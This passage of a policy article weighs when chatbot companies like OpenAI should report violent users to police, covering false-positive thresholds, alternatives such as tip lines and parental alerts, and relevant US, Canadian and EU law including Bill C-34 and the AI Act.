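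That could matter legally, because Florida's law applies to threats made in a way that allows another person to view them. A prosecutor could argue that Anthropic's staff could read the conversation and did. Her lawyer could answer that someone writing in what she takes to be a private diary isn't threatening anyone. The case may depend on which argument the court accepts rather than on whether she would have attacked the office.

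A conviction for sending a threat would be poor ground truth for an intent detector, because a person can commit that offence without planning to carry out the threat. If Anthropic or OpenAI counted every such conviction as a correct prediction of violence, the detector's measured precision would be too high.

### When should a company call the police?

One reason to report earlier is that missing an attack does far more harm than sending police to someone who isn't planning one. If a missed mass shooting is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless police visit, a visit would reduce expected harm whenever the chance of an attack was above about 0.01%, provided that the visit would prevent it. If visits prevented only one attack in ten, the threshold would rise to about 0.1%, which would still mean visiting up to 1,000 people for each one who was planning an attack. Reviewers who require an imminent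 and credible plan are presumably using a much higher threshold.

Police can also find out things that a chatbot company can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened a classmate. If the company only bans the user, police don't get the chance to check. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the user kept talking to ChatGPT through another account after the first was banned.

One argument against reporting users to police is that a visit can startle them and escalate into serious harm. Van Dort warns of this in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, and OpenAI has raised the same risk. Officers who have heard about a "credible threat" may arrive expecting a gunman and find someone who is suicidal, confused or angry about a bad day at work. The harm can also go well beyond a visit. If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, he lost 54 days of freedom and remains separated from his son.

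The calculation also treats each report as separate, ignoring how a policy of reporting at 0.1% would change the behavior of police and users. Police who found nothing at 999 addresses might well take the thousandth less seriously. Users would learn that mentioning a violent thought could bring police to their home, and many would stop mentioning such thoughts, including some who would have accepted help. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm people down and direct them to crisis lines or to somebody they trust, which can't work if they keep quiet. People with real plans have the strongest reason to hide them, and they can switch to another chatbot or run a model on their own computer. Innocent people might then make up an even larger share of those still reported.

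The Tumbler Ridge case is a good argument for a lower reporting threshold in the narrow group of cases where several reviewers have read the whole conversation and independently think that the danger is real. That would add few reports, while applying the same threshold to everyone the software flags would add a great many. The case doesn't settle whether the threshold should be lower in general, because it shows the harm from one missed report but not the harm from all the extra reports that a lower threshold would have produced.

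Companies also have options between a ban and a police report. Van Dort proposes a tip line where outside experts would read companies' reports and decide which ones the police should see. This would take a difficult decision away from companies that have their own interests at stake, but the experts would face the same low base rate.

When a user is a teenager, a company can contact a parent first. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their child's account over violence, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. That may be safer than a police visit in most families, though not if the parent is violent or is the intended victim. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may suspend the account if this happens several times. This stops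 the chatbot from reinforcing the fixation, but it could also cut off someone who had begun to talk about their distress.

Other changes don't depend on judging intent. ChatGPT is to give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and to give teenagers less practical information about weapons even when nothing suggests violence. Historians and worried parents will sometimes get worse answers as a result, but such a mistake only withholds some information and doesn't lead to a police visit.

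### What the law requires

When Van Dort wrote about the shooting in the months after it, neither Canadian nor US law required OpenAI to report the account. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers from giving customers' messages to the government, but it makes an exception if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Canada's privacy law also allows disclosure in an emergency, and both laws leave the decision to the company.

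Van Dort wants lawmakers to make reporting compulsory and suggests US child protection law as a model. Under that law, providers that know of child sexual abuse material must report it or face fines of up to $850,000, but they have no duty to search for it. A similar rule for violence might lead some companies to look for threats less, because they would only have to report the ones they knew about. It would also be much harder to define what a company must report, since there is no agreed point at which a violent fantasy becomes a threat.

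Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would cover chatbots as well as social media, require chatbot services to intervene in crises, and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It would not create a general duty to report dangerous users. Instead, operators would have to publish their policies and statistics about events that fall under them, according to Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*. Those statistics might include some of the figures missing from OpenAI's announcement. The commission could also issue guidance on when a service should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

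The bill would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, and Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that later regulations would settle many important details. Critics still expect companies to be overcautious. An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would give companies a strong incentive to do more than the law requires. That seems plausible, because a company that reports too many people is less likely to make the news than one that fails to report a killer.

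On 5 December 2026 the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, where the minister responsible had recently cited Tumbler Ridge to support it, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

European Union law both imposes a duty to report and limits prediction. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Van Dort cites this article as a precedent, although it is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

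Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling the person or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

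It is unclear how far the Act's ban applies to a chatbot company's own safety checks, but the distinction is useful. A user who names a school, a date and a weapon supplies facts that a reviewer can assess and the police can investigate. A score that rises because a user is young, lonely and interested in guns is much closer to what the Act prohibits. The word "solely" makes the ban narrow, because a company could combine such a score with one suspicious message and argue that it had relied on more than a profile. Data protection law would still apply to the profile.
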